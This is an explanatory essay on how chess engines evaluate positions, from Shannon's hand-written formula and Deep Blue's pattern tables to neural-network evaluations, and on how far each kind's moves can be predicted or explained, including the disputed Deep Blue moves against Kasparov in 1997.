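# From hand-written to self-taught chess engines, and how predictable each kind is

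## How a chess engine chooses a move, and what it means to predict one

A chess engine is a computer program that takes a chess position and picks a move. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950), a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, proposed a program with two parts: a search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation, which gives a position a number for which side stands better. Engines still have both parts, but the evaluation has changed greatly. For decades people wrote it by hand, as a list of features to count and how much each was worth. In the strongest engines, a neural network now computes it. A written list seems easier to predict and explain than a trained network, though how far that is true depends on what one wants to predict.

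### Search and evaluation

In principle, a perfect player needs no estimates. Chess has no chance or hidden information, so with best play every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and a machine could find out which by following every line to the end of the game. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about $10^{120}$. He calculated that a machine checking a million variations a second would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move.

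An engine therefore looks a limited distance ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Shannon's sample formula counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. It subtracts 0.5 for each pawn with certain structural weaknesses and adds 0.1 for each legal move a side has, a count called mobility. It then subtracts Black's total from White's, so a positive number favours White. Each item is a *term* of the evaluation, and the number that multiplies it is its *weight*. Shannon described the 0.5 and 0.1 weights as "merely the writer's rough estimate".

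Such a formula is deliberately crude. *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950) observed that a programmer has to reduce skilled players' subtle and complex concepts to their simplest form. The formula also fails when it is applied partway through a series of captures. If White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back, the formula counts White as a queen ahead, even though the lead will last only one move. Shannon proposed following captures and other forcing moves until the position is quiet, and only then applying the formula. Later programs adopted this method in various forms.

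### A worked example

Suppose White has two possible moves, and Black has two replies to each. Move A wins a pawn but leaves White's pieces cramped, while move B gives them room but wins nothing. The evaluation is White's material minus Black's, plus 0.1 for each legal move White has more than Black, or minus 0.1 for each it has fewer.

| White's move | Black's reply | Material | Mobility | Evaluation at 0.1 per move | Evaluation at 0.2 per move |
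|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +1 | −4 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| A | A2 | +1 | −6 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| B | B1 | 0 | +3 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| B | B2 | 0 | +8 | +0.8 | +1.6 |

In the column for 0.1, Black wants the number low, so Black would answer A with A2, which makes A worth +0.4. Black would answer B with B1, which makes B worth +0.3. White wants the number high and plays A. The best position for White in the column, worth +0.8, comes after B, but White can reach it only if Black chooses a worse reply. Under this rule, called *minimax*, a player assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the player, then picks the move whose worst case is best. A deeper search alternates the two steps, working back from the last positions to the first move.

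Doubling the weight on mobility lowers move A's score to −0.2 and raises move B's to +0.6, so White now plays B in the same position. If the weight is *w*, then A is worth 1 − 6*w* and B is worth 3*w*, and the two are equal when *w* is one ninth. The program therefore takes the pawn at 0.11 but not at 0.12. Shannon thought this was convenient because a programmer could change the machine's style of play by altering a few coefficients. With four end positions, a line of algebra finds the switching point. Shannon estimated that a search of three moves by each side would reach a billion end positions, and at that size the practical way to learn what a new weight does is to run the program.

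### Pruning and its costs

Programs can skip part of this work without changing the answer. In the 0.1 column, suppose the program has scored move A at +0.4 and then finds that the reply B1 to move B gives +0.3. Black can already hold B below A, so the program skips B2, whose value cannot matter. This is called *alpha-beta pruning*, after the two bounds, alpha and beta, that the program tracks to recognise such cases. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, notes that programmers knew of cuts like this by 1958, and that the idea may go back to John McCarthy's group at MIT.

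The saving depends on the order of the moves. With *W* moves in every position and a search *D* half-moves deep, plain minimax evaluates $W^D$ end positions. If the program always happens to try the best move first, alpha-beta needs only

$$W^{\lceil D/2 \rceil} + W^{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor} - 1,$$

where the brackets round *D*/2 up and down. For the small example that gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 positions out of 4, as above. For chess, Marsland puts *W* at about 35. Four half-moves then take 2,449 evaluations at best, where minimax takes 1,500,625.

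Alpha-beta is safe because it drops only moves that provably cannot affect the result. Forward pruning drops moves that merely look poor, and Marsland judged the methods of the time unreliable and advised programmers to avoid them. Later engines adopted forward pruning anyway. Stockfish's volunteer developers say that version 15.1 of their free engine, at a depth of 50 half-moves, follows an average of about 1.5 moves per position and discards more than 90% of moves. That comes to some 640 million positions, which a modern computer can manage. But the engine can overlook a short forced mate that plain minimax would find at a much lower depth.

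### Measuring strength

*Elo* is a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings implies an expected score, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. In the tables of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, the stronger player is expected to score 76% of the points with a lead of about 200 and 92% with a lead of about 400. Stockfish (2026) reports that version 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18. A 44-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 56% in FIDE's tables.

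An expected score is an average, so very different sets of results can produce the same one. In an example from the Stockfish project, one engine wins 19 games against another, loses 2 and draws 79. It scores 58.5 out of 100, a lead of about 60 Elo points, even though it almost never loses. Strong engines draw nearly every game from balanced positions, so testers often start from positions that favour one side, which widens the rating gap. Ratings are also comparable only within the group of players that produced them, so Stockfish's ratings above 4,000 on some lists cannot be compared with a human champion's FIDE rating.

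### From written terms to trained networks

A *neural network* is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. *Training* means giving the network many examples, each with a target such as the result of the game, and adjusting the weights slightly after each one to move the output toward the target. In *self-play*, the program produces its own examples by playing against itself. The 0.1 in Shannon's formula is the value of one legal move, so anyone can argue that it should be higher, but a single weight deep inside a network has no stated meaning to argue about.

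Four ways of building an evaluation have followed one another:

- From 1950: hand-written terms and weights. A person decides what to count and what each item is worth.
- From 1959 in checkers and 1982 in chess: hand-written terms with tuned weights. A person decides what to count, and a program adjusts the values.
- From 2017: networks trained by self-play, beginning with AlphaZero, from the company DeepMind.
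- From 2020: fast networks trained on other engines' judgements, such as Stockfish's NNUE, which runs on an ordinary processor.

The dates mark when each method began, and the methods overlapped for years. Arthur Samuel, the checkers pioneer, fixed the value of an extra checker and let a program adjust the other weights around it, according to *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation*. For chess, the Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning* page begins with a method that Thomas Nitsche described in 1982. Anantharaman later tuned a software version of Deep Thought, the forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue, to match the moves of human masters as often as possible. According to the wiki, two developers of the checkers program Chinook tried Deep Thought's approach in 1990, but the resulting weights were not as good as those they had set by hand.

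Stockfish once evaluated positions with a formula written by people, but it now uses a network trained on another program's evaluations. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, from August 2020, describes a network trained on evaluations of millions of positions, each produced by a moderately deep search. For version 19, Stockfish used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a network from Leela, a separate open-source engine.

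### Four kinds of prediction

People who call a chess engine predictable may mean any of four things. *Move prediction* is saying which move the engine will play. *Result prediction* is saying how a game or match will end. *Explanation* is saying afterwards what caused a move. *Failure prediction* is saying in which kinds of position the engine will go wrong. An engine can be predictable in one of these senses but not in another.

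In the worked example, the first and third come together, because a reader can work out by hand both that White will play A and why. With each available move weighted at 0.1, the extra pawn is worth more than the mobility White gives up for it. This explanation can be tested, because it implies that White's choice will change once the weight rises above one ninth.

Anyone with a copy of a deterministic chess engine, the same settings and enough computing time can find out its move before it plays, whether a person wrote its evaluation or a network learned it. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which publishes tests for comparing computer processors, included a modified copy of Stockfish 15 with both a hand-written and a neural evaluation in its 2026 collection. SPEC's *706.stockfish_r* has the program analyse six positions from famous games to a depth of 26 with the hand-written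 evaluation, then the same six and five more with the network. The output lists the depth, the evaluation and the number of positions searched, and it must match a file of expected results. The program is deterministic when it runs on a single thread, that is, as one sequence of steps, so the same input gives the same output.

That person may still not know why the engine chose the move. Stockfish's developers are in this situation every day. Before submitting a change to the code, they run a standard set of searches and note the total number of positions visited, which serves as a signature of the version. An example in Stockfish's *Creating my first test* is 4,190,940. A script supplied to Stockfish's maintainers blocks any change whose description lacks either such a number or the words "No functional change". If a programmer meant only to tidy the code and the count changes by even one,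 something in the search is different. This is an excellent check on behaviour, and it doesn't require anyone to understand a single move. On the same page, the developers tell a user who wants the engine to comment on its moves that this is not possible and that the user will have to write the logic for it. A complete record of four million positions would contain the cause of a move somewhere, but to explain the move, someone would have to find that cause and say what would have happened otherwise.

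Shannon pointed out that a program's designer can, in principle, calculate its move in any position, but that this takes too long to be practical. A search three moves deep for each side ends in a billion positions, and a person evaluating one per second would need more than 30 years to get through them. A second computer could do the same work fast enough, but that is closer to repeating the engine's decision than to predicting it.

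The copy also has to match in details unrelated to chess. In *Stockfish randomicity*, amchess (2023) asked on a forum why the engine did not always repeat its moves, and a user called syzygy replied that even a single-threaded search has only a "fake determinism". Changing the size of the hash table, the memory where the program stores positions it has already searched, changes the moves too. Most people run a strong engine on several threads, and the order of operations then varies from run to run. SPEC says that nobody can reasonably make such a search deterministic, and that users are sometimes surprised to get a different best move from the same position. Shannon had wanted some randomness, because an opponent who has beaten a machine that always repeats itself can win again by playing the same game.

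None of this makes results harder to predict. Someone who cannot guess a single move of Stockfish's next game against a human can still be almost certain that Stockfish will win. The engine's evaluation is now also a forecast of the result. It once measured an advantage in pawns, but Stockfish's developers have rescaled it, using results from the engine's games against itself, so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Variation between games also helps in testing new versions because, as syzygy argued in the same thread, the only way to know whether a change improves play is to play thousands of different games.

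Predicting a program's failures requires some knowledge of how its search works, but not a copy of the program or its rating. Marsland describes a position in which a White bishop attacks Black's queen along a diagonal and Black cannot save it. Black can block the bishop with a pawn, and then with another after the bishop takes the first. Four such sacrifices delay the loss of the queen beyond the eighth half-move. A program that searches only eight half-moves ahead therefore evaluates the position as if the sacrifices had saved the queen, and plays the first of these useless moves. This is the *horizon effect*, and Marsland wrote in 1986 that every chess program showed it. Anyone who knows that a search stops at a fixed depth can foresee trouble wherever a player can delay a loss but not prevent it. Similarly, anyone who knows that Stockfish discards most moves can foresee that it will miss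 some short mates. This would be hard to foresee from its neural network alone, because rules written by programmers discard those moves.

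## What the design papers show about hand-written engines

Designers of hand-written engines published many of their evaluation criteria, so a reader can learn from their papers which features an engine counts, and often why, without running it. What else a reader can infer from those features depends on how the engine combines them, and the ways of combining them changed a good deal between 1950 and 1997.

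### From seven weights to eight thousand

With $\Delta$ standing for White's count minus Black's, Shannon's sample formula is

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \dots$$

The letters from *K* to *P* stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. *D*, *S* and *I* are doubled, backward and isolated pawns, and *M* is mobility. The king's value of 200 is larger than all the other terms combined, so the same formula covers checkmate.

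In Shannon's 1950 evaluation function, an extra pawn is worth as much as ten extra legal moves, and it offsets two weak pawns. Shannon described the principles behind such figures as generalisations from many games, and thought that almost any of them would fail in some position. In an appendix he listed further candidates, such as advanced knights, rooks on open files and attacks on the squares around a king, but gave them no weights and said that experiment should settle the values. He deliberately left out forks and discovered checks because the search would find them, so the list of terms covered only part of what the program would take into account.

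Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had an evaluation of the same basic kind. Its builders Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) explain in *Deep Blue* that each of its chess chips recognised about 8,000 patterns and added up their values. The team could set 8,150 numbers, of which 54 were in registers, for single features such as having both bishops, and 8,096 were in tables, where the chip looked up a value for a combination of circumstances. Some entries stood for impossible cases, such as a pawn on the first rank, and many others held several values each.

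Mobility is one example of how evaluation functions grew. Shannon gave every legal move the same value, 0.1. Deep Blue's chip graded control of each of the 64 squares on a 16-level scale, from complete control by Black to complete control by White. It then looked up the value for that square and level in a table of 1,024 numbers.

Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* gives the aim as encoding every evaluation term from chess books, then adding terms for every known weakness of computers. Many terms therefore began as fixes. The 1996 version of Deep Blue recognised about 6,400 features, and the team added some later ones after seeing specific faults in that year's games against Kasparov and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Cray Blitz, a rival program that ran on a supercomputer, grew in the same way. Bob, who described its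 evaluation in a newsgroup post, called the procedures a direct result of analysing the many games it had played. Such a list of terms is a good guide only to the failures that designers had already met.

Deep Blue's evaluation used 8,000 values, and the team wrote rules for how groups of related values should compare with each other, because setting each value separately would have been unmanageable. Before each search, a program called the evaluation function generator worked out values to suit the position on the board and loaded them into the chips. The same position could therefore receive different scores in two searches that started from different points in the game. If queens were exchanged during a search, some values still suited a position with queens on the board. Campbell and colleagues thought it would help greatly to recompute the values after such a change, but the generator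 was too slow.

### One entry in the rook table

Campbell and colleagues explain one table in detail, the one for rooks on files. A file is one of the board's eight columns, and rooks are most useful on files that pawns do not block. For each file, the chip looks up one value for White's rooks and another for Black's, using five facts about the file to select the entry. For example, White might have a rook on the f-file, with no pawns on that file and Black's king castled on g8, one file over.

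| Index | What it describes | Possible values | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unopposed | Whether an enemy pawn stands on the file | 2 | No enemy pawn |
| Blockage | What stands in the rook's way | 4 | Rook can safely reach the last two ranks |
| Semi-open | Whether White has a pawn on the file | 2 | No White pawn |
| Rook count | White rooks not behind White's own pawns | 3 | One |
| Centrality | How close the file is to the centre | 4 | f-file, one step from the two central files |

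Multiplying the possibilities gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 entries for each side. The meaning of the four blockage values depends on whether there is an enemy pawn on the file. They describe whether the rook can get through if there is no pawn, and how well Black protects the pawn if there is one.

Each entry contains three numbers. The *base* value is added directly to the total, as in Shannon's formula. The other two are multipliers, each equal to 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. One is for games in which the kings have castled on opposite sides, where attacks tend to be fiercer, and the other is for games in which they have castled on the same side. When the file is next to the enemy king, the chip also multiplies the base value by whichever multiplier applies and passes the result to a separate calculation of king safety.

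The paper does not give the actual values, so suppose the base is 20 and the multiplier is 2 if White and Black castled on opposite sides and 1 if they castled on the same side. The rook adds 20 to the total either way. It also adds 40 to the king-safety calculation in the first case and 20 in the second.

The chip next scales king safety by the material left on the board. With most pieces present it can count in full, while in an endgame it shrinks to almost nothing. In simplified form, the part of the evaluation that involves this rook is

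$$b + s\,g(mb + r),$$

where *b* is the base value, *m* the multiplier, *s* the scaling for material, and *r* everything else that bears on the king's safety. Campbell and colleagues describe the king-safety function, here *g*, only as non-linear and quite complex. At this point the evaluation stops being a simple sum of terms. In a formula like Shannon's, an open file would be worth the same amount in every position. In Deep Blue's, the amount depends on where both kings went, how many pieces remain and what else is attacking the king, so no single weight gives the value of the file.

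Hsu (1999) explains in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that, before a king had castled, the chip made three king-safety evaluations, one for castling on each side and one for staying in the centre. It blended them according to how easy it was to castle and which of the three places looked safest. The chip could also treat pawns as partly transparent, so that a rook behind a pawn in a position to capture an enemy pawn received about half the value of an open file.

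Some behaviour can still be predicted from the design. Deep Blue gave king safety less weight as pieces left the board, which favoured exchanging pieces whenever its own king was the less safe of the two. Campbell and colleagues point this out, but a reader could have worked it out from the scaling rule alone. The rule predicts only a tendency, though, because thousands of other values also affect the choice of move in any given position.

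### From the tables to a move

In most positions the chip did not use the rook table. It first made a fast evaluation of the large terms that were easy to compute, such as the value and placement of the pieces. If the result was clear enough, the chip skipped the slow evaluation, which scanned the board file by file and included the rook table. Hsu reports that about half the positions in a very shallow search needed the slow evaluation, but only around 15% did at realistic depths. The chip used a running estimate from its recent slow evaluations to determine whether it could skip the next one, so whether the rook table counted in a position could depend on which other positions the chip had just evaluated.

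In its longer searches during the 1997 match, Deep Blue searched an average of 126 million positions per second, or about 23 billion in three minutes. The score of any one position affected the move only if it survived a long series of minimax comparisons.

The rules that guided the search were also written down, and the paper outlines the main one in 37 lines of code. When a move forced the reply, the search gave credit to the line, and a line with enough credit was searched more deeply. The builders tested this on two positions from the 1997 match, using a smaller version of the machine. One contained forcing tactics, and the other would not normally be considered tactical. A search with a nominal depth of 12 half-moves reached an estimated maximum of 29 to 39 in the first and 30 to 40 in the second. Campbell and colleagues had written the rule themselves, but they learned where it would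 lead by running it, and they concluded that the second position was "rather tactical after all".

Their paper is good evidence of what each term was for and whether it was meant to raise or lower a position's score. It cannot show whether a term decided a particular move, because that depends on what the engine found in the billions of positions it searched, which only a record of the search could show. Without the weights, a reader cannot even recompute the score of a single position.

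### Letting a program choose the weights

Shannon considered a higher-level program that would change the terms and weights based on the results of games, but he thought the methods available were not very practical. By the late 1980s the Deep Thought team was adjusting its weights automatically, but it used the games of human masters. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, describe an evaluation with about 120 parameters and a collection of 900 master games. Gomboc, Buro and Marsland, in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*, give the number of games as 868 and say that the team used the winners' moves. The team defined the best weights as those that made the machine agree with the masters most often, a definition it acknowledged was arbitrary.

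One method, *hill climbing*, changed a single parameter, searched every position in the collection again, and kept going in the same direction if the number of matching moves rose. Doing this for every parameter would have taken years. Andreas Nowatzyk, a member of the team, found a faster way. He assumed that the position after a master's move was better by some amount *d* than each position the master could have chosen instead. If $F_i$ is the amount of feature *i* in a position and $a_i$ is its weight, the task is to make

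$$\sum_j \left(\sum_i a_i\,[F_i(\text{chosen}_j)-F_i(\text{rejected}_j)]-d_j\right)^2$$

as small as possible, where *j* runs over the pairs of chosen and rejected positions. This is a least-squares fit, the standard way of drawing a line through scattered points, and it adjusts all the weights together. The calculation took a few days. It is this easy only because the terms add up. A non-linear function like Deep Blue's king safety would not fit into it directly.

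Hsu and colleagues judged the tuned evaluation no worse than the hand-tuned ones in the academic programs Cray Blitz and Hitech, but worse than those in the best commercial machines. Matching masters' moves was also an imperfect goal. In some tuning runs the program agreed with more of the masters' moves and played slightly better, but its scores for good and bad moves drew closer together and its play became more erratic. Gomboc and colleagues report that the team concluded that agreeing with grandmasters was "not really the same thing" as playing more strongly.

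The results were sometimes easy to interpret. When the team let the program adjust whole tables, Murray Campbell, who had designed the evaluation, recognised chess principles in the new values that he had not included. Human starting values also mattered less than one might expect. In later experiments with a software version of Deep Thought, Anantharaman tuned the weights from scratch and reached 98% of the evaluation's performance in about a week. Tuning from the best existing weights instead gained 34 rating points.

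For Deep Blue, the team went back to setting most weights by hand but checked them with two programs. The first searched for features whose weights seemed to have little effect, on the theory that such features needed more context to be useful. It flagged piece mobility, king safety and rooks on files, among others, and the team changed all three significantly for the 1997 chip. The rook table described above therefore came partly from an automated search for weak spots in an earlier table.

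The second program compared the evaluation's preferences with experts' moves, using a method developed by Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher. The comparison showed that the hand-set weights for pawn shelter, the protection that pawns give their own king, were systematically too low. The team raised them before the 1997 match, and Campbell and colleagues mention some evidence that play improved. The designers knew what these weights meant and could read every value, but they had not noticed that the whole group was too low.

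Such errors were usually slow to find. According to Gomboc and colleagues, programmers typically adjusted weights by hand over many years, because the main way to judge a change was to play many games and interpret the results. Their method relied on the fact that minimax uses only the order of positions, not how much better one is than another. They adjusted eleven weights in an existing chess program so that it would rank positions in the right order, and the program played as well with the tuned weights as with the hand-set ones.

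### Why the field chose deep search

Shannon thought the simplest kind of program, which follows every line to a fixed depth, would be slow and play weakly. He called it *type A*. He preferred *type B*, which picks promising lines and follows forcing ones further, as strong players do. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Ensmenger (2011) gives a historian's account of why type A won.

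In his view, minimax suited the conditions in which people worked. It was easy to program, even on tiny machines, and the 1976 program Microchess fit in 1,024 bytes of memory. Programmers could change one part without breaking the rest, and a faster computer made the program stronger. Chess also had ratings and tournaments, so researchers could demonstrate steady progress when there was little to demonstrate in other areas of AI. After Chess 4.0 won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned type B.

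Ensmenger thinks this had a downside. Researchers called chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists used to study heredity in general. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, had argued in 1958 that a chess program should make good moves for the right reasons, because the purpose was to simulate human thought. But tournaments rewarded good moves whatever the reasons behind them. John McCarthy complained in 1997 that it was as if geneticists had bred fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly "very fast fruit flies". Ensmenger adds that computer chess never had a second productive period, as fruit-fly research did. He wrote that six years before AlphaZero, and the claim is no longer true.

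Hsu and colleagues describe an "emulation camp", which wanted programs to play as people do, and an "engineering camp", which took over in the 1970s when it became clear that each extra half-move of search added about 200 rating points. With alpha-beta pruning, an extra half-move meant searching about six times as many positions, so a computer 36 times as fast would gain roughly 400 points. On these figures, performance rose linearly with search depth, whereas Ensmenger says it rose linearly with hardware. *Computer Chess and Search* treats a playoff win by Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Laboratories, as perhaps the best evidence of its time that deeper search makes up for missing knowledge. The paper also says that Cray Blitz at first discarded unpromising moves, but the time saved was often not worth the risk.

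These explanations are compatible. Two hundred points a step was a strong argument for deep search, but only among people who had agreed to measure success in points. Ensmenger is less convincing when he calls minimax programs intrinsically ignorant and mentions evidence that they did better the less they knew about chess. Deep Blue's builders came to believe otherwise. Hsu recalls that in 1984 the international master David Levy exploited typical weaknesses of computers to beat Cray Blitz 4–0, although the two were of comparable strength. For the 1997 chip, Hsu put chess knowledge ahead of speed, and the team spent most of the time between the two Kasparov matches on the evaluation. Campbell and colleagues also made the search highly selective, rather than purely type A, because strong human players can calculate further along important lines than any uniform search could reach.

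McCarthy wanted general theories of intelligence, and a table about rooks does not provide one. Still, the best-known hand-written engine was far more sophisticated than a fast search with a crude formula at the end. According to Hsu, the list of terms kept growing because a chess computer optimises exactly what its programmers tell it to, and has no common sense to stop it when the result is absurd. The team therefore had to write down chess knowledge that the chess books did not cover.

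## What Deep Blue's builders could explain about its moves

Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997. People wanted explanations for some of its moves in both matches. Nobody was better placed to give them than the IBM team, which had designed the chips, chosen the evaluation terms and kept records of the searches.

### A search too large to read

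Three weeks after the first match, the journalist John Horgan interviewed Deep Blue's builders for the *Scientific American* article *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. When an IBM publicist suggested that they explain certain moves from the game Deep Blue had won, Murray Campbell answered that this was hard because the search had covered some 20 billion moves. Feng-hsiung Hsu added that the team could see only one line of them. Chung-Jen Tan, the team's manager, said that even recording so many positions was difficult, so the computer printed only its *principal line*, the sequence of best moves for both sides.

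A principal line shows the moves the engine predicts will follow its own, but not why the alternatives scored lower. In the earlier example with moves A and B, the printout would give A, the reply A2 and the score +0.4, but it would not show that B's score was within a tenth of a pawn of A's.

Tan did explain one episode near the end of the game, when Deep Blue ignored Kasparov's threat of checkmate. He said the machine had examined every move to a depth of 12 half-moves, and some lines further, and had found that it was one step ahead. Anyone can test that explanation by playing through the forcing lines to see who gives mate first. A quiet move is harder to explain this way, because its lines end in positions whose scores differ by fractions of a pawn, and the choice depends on many of them.

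Horgan also asked whether the computer always made the same move in a given position. Hsu replied that it did not, even with the same program on the same hardware. *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE*, a report on the machine, gives part of Hsu's reason. When two moves had equal scores, Deep Blue played whichever it found first, and its many processors did not always finish their work in the same order. Campbell told Horgan that minor changes at the start of a search could greatly change its outcome.

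Campbell and colleagues describe Deep Blue's parallel search as non-deterministic and difficult to debug. Programmers normally investigate a fault by reproducing it, but a fault that depends on which processor finishes first may not happen again.

### The rook move in game 1

Deep Blue, playing Black, was already losing the first game of the 1997 match when it moved a rook to d1 on move 44 (written 44...Rd1, with the dots marking a move by Black). The move lost at once, and the game ended after Kasparov's reply.

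Hsu explained the move in his 2002 book *Behind Deep Blue*. *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, an online discussion with the chess programmer Robert Hyatt, quotes the relevant passages. Deep Blue had intended to play 44...Rf5, which would have prolonged the game, but a bug made it play the other rook move. The bug had appeared before, in a training match against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen, when a smaller version of the machine suddenly gave up a pawn for no apparent reason. Hsu traced that random move to the way the program handled its time limits. Joseph Hoane, the team's programmer, fixed the bug on the night after game 1. By then it had troubled the team for more than a month, so the builders knew that their machine might make a senseless move but could not predict when.

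Campbell gave a matching account to the radio producer Stephanie Foo in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. He said the machine was calculating a move that would hold out as long as possible, then switched to a different one at the last second. In some later retellings, Deep Blue could not choose between moves and fell back on a random one. That does not fit either builder's account, since both say the machine had already settled on a sensible move.

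How Kasparov interpreted the move is much less certain. The best-known version comes from the statistician Nate Silver, who interviewed Campbell for his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*. Silver wrote that Kasparov took the strange move as a sign of superior intelligence, and that this false impression contributed to his loss in game 2. Campbell was more careful, saying that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue", as MacSurfer quotes him from the book. Campbell told Foo he had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic of the move. He called the rest his theory, and said that only Kasparov could confirm it.

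Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that he had asked Kasparov about the bug. Greengard said Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and denied that the move affected his later play. A page on Kasparov's website, *Man vs Machine*, includes the claim that he attributed the move to superior intelligence, but it credits that reading to Silver and still has an encyclopedia's "citation needed" tag, so it is hardly an admission by Kasparov. The claim about Kasparov's thinking therefore rests on Silver's retelling and something Campbell heard, and Kasparov, who had his own reasons to deny it, rejected it.

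Hyatt, who had been writing chess programs for decades, is a better-documented case of someone mistaking the bug for deep calculation. He first dismissed the story of a random move as nonsense. According to another participant in the discussion, he had also argued that 44...Rd1 might have been the best move Deep Blue could find, which would have required an extraordinarily deep search. After reading the passages from Hsu's book, he accepted that there had been a bug.

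Journalists mistakenly attributed good moves in game 2 to the bug, which Hoane had fixed before that game. Klint Finley, writing in *Wired* in 2012, quoted the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's praise of an "incredibly refined move" and reported that the bug had produced it, but Seirawan was talking about game 2. TIME likewise suggested that the move behind Kasparov's accusation of cheating was a glitch, but the moves that upset him in game 2 were good ones.

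### The disputed moves in game 2

Deep Blue had White in game 2, and after 35 moves Kasparov was under pressure and had left some pawns open to attack. The queen move 36.Qb6 would have won material, and The Independent reported that grandmasters in the audience predicted it. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns with 36.axb5 and then placed its bishop on e4, blocking a black pawn whose advance was Kasparov's only real chance of counterplay.

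In *Deep Blue's cheating move*, the chess writer Albert Silver (2015) reprints the notes that grandmaster John Nunn wrote on the game at the time. Nunn thought that taking two pawns with the queen would have given Black considerable counterplay, and said that most computers, including the commercial programs Fritz and Hiarcs, took them immediately. He asked whether Deep Blue had rejected the capture through very deep analysis or whether there was "some subtle programming involved".

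Part of the answer is in IBM's log entry for move 37, when the queen move was still available. Hyatt reproduces the entry. The scores below are in hundredths of a pawn.

| Depth in half-moves | Score of 37.Qb6 | Score of 37.Be4 | Seconds elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 53 | not the leading move | 9 |
| 10 | 55 | not the leading move | 33 |
| 11 | 32 | 37 | 182 |

Deep Blue rated the queen move highest until its search reached a depth of 11. The queen move's score then fell, and the bishop move overtook it by one twentieth of a pawn. If the search had stopped a step earlier, Deep Blue would have played the queen move, as Kasparov expected of a computer. Hyatt gave the position to his own program, Crafty, which also started with the queen move and changed to the bishop move within about 30 seconds. He concluded that Kasparov had misjudged the tactics, and that fast hardware and an ordinary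 search were enough to explain Deep Blue's choice.

Deep Blue's designers stressed its evaluation function and called one of its rook features critical to game 2. According to Mark Robert Anderson's 2017 article in The Conversation, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin taught the team that it is sometimes better to place pieces on a closed file first and choose later when to open it, and the programmers added this idea to the code. The feature belongs with the treatment of rooks on files described earlier, in which a rook could receive credit for a file that its own pawn still blocked.

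The game record on the Chessprogramming wiki fits this account well. By move 25, Deep Blue had both rooks on the a-file behind its own pawn. It opened the file only at move 36, and its queen and a rook then entered Kasparov's position along that file.

Hyatt's explanation and the designers' are compatible, because the choice depended on both the search and the evaluation. The log cannot show how much each contributed. It gives one total for each line without breaking it down by the thousands of features, so a reader cannot see what the rooks were worth.

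### Kasparov's suspicion and the logs

Kasparov had laid a trap based on how computers usually played. Greengard told Foo that Kasparov had certain lures that machines always took, and that he found it disorienting when Deep Blue declined this one. Kasparov's prediction was reasonable for the chess computers of 1997, and Nunn's remark about Fritz and Hiarcs supports it. It failed because Deep Blue searched further and had an evaluation he had never been able to study.

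Later in the same game, Deep Blue apparently blundered by moving its king to the wrong square, which would have let Kasparov force a draw by perpetual check. Kasparov resigned after White's 45th move and learned of the draw from friends by the next morning. *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, a news report from the time of the match, quotes him as still not understanding how the machine could have missed it. Deep Blue had earlier resisted a lure that no computer was supposed to resist, and he suspected that a human had helped it do so. When asked directly whether he was accusing IBM of cheating, he said that things had happened in the match that were well beyond his understanding. Tan replied that the computer had received no human assistance during the games.

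Kasparov asked for printouts of the machine's analysis. In *Mind over Machine*, Hoekenga (2007) reports that IBM refused during the match, and that Benjamin later defended the refusal by pointing out that nobody expects a human player to reveal his analysis halfway through a match. IBM did agree to give a copy of the logs to a neutral party. It gave Kasparov the printouts the day after the match ended, but he was still dissatisfied because they showed which lines the computer had considered, but not why it chose one of them. The public couldn't see them until after IBM had retired the machine.

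His complaint about the logs' contents was fair. In a comment under Albert Silver's article, signed with Benjamin's name, the grandmaster wrote that even the programmers could learn only so much from the logs. He added that the logs showed each move as the machine's main line just before it was played. That is useful evidence against human interference, although by Hsu's account 44...Rd1 in game 1 should be an exception to this pattern.

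Other log entries help explain particular moves. In *Komodo 8*, Albert Silver (2014) compares the logs of games 3 and 4 with Nunn's notes and a modern engine's analysis. In game 3, Deep Blue moved its king into the corner, and Nunn commented that the computer could not find a constructive plan. The log shows that its first choice changed at successive search depths from a rook move to a pawn move and then to the king move, with scores only a few hundredths of a pawn apart. Deep Blue played the king move because that move scored slightly higher than the others when time ran out. In game 4, the log shows that Deep Blue had predicted a certain pawn advance by Kasparov and had already found the rook move that holds the draw. Nunn had believed in 1998 that Kasparov missed a win by not playing that advance.

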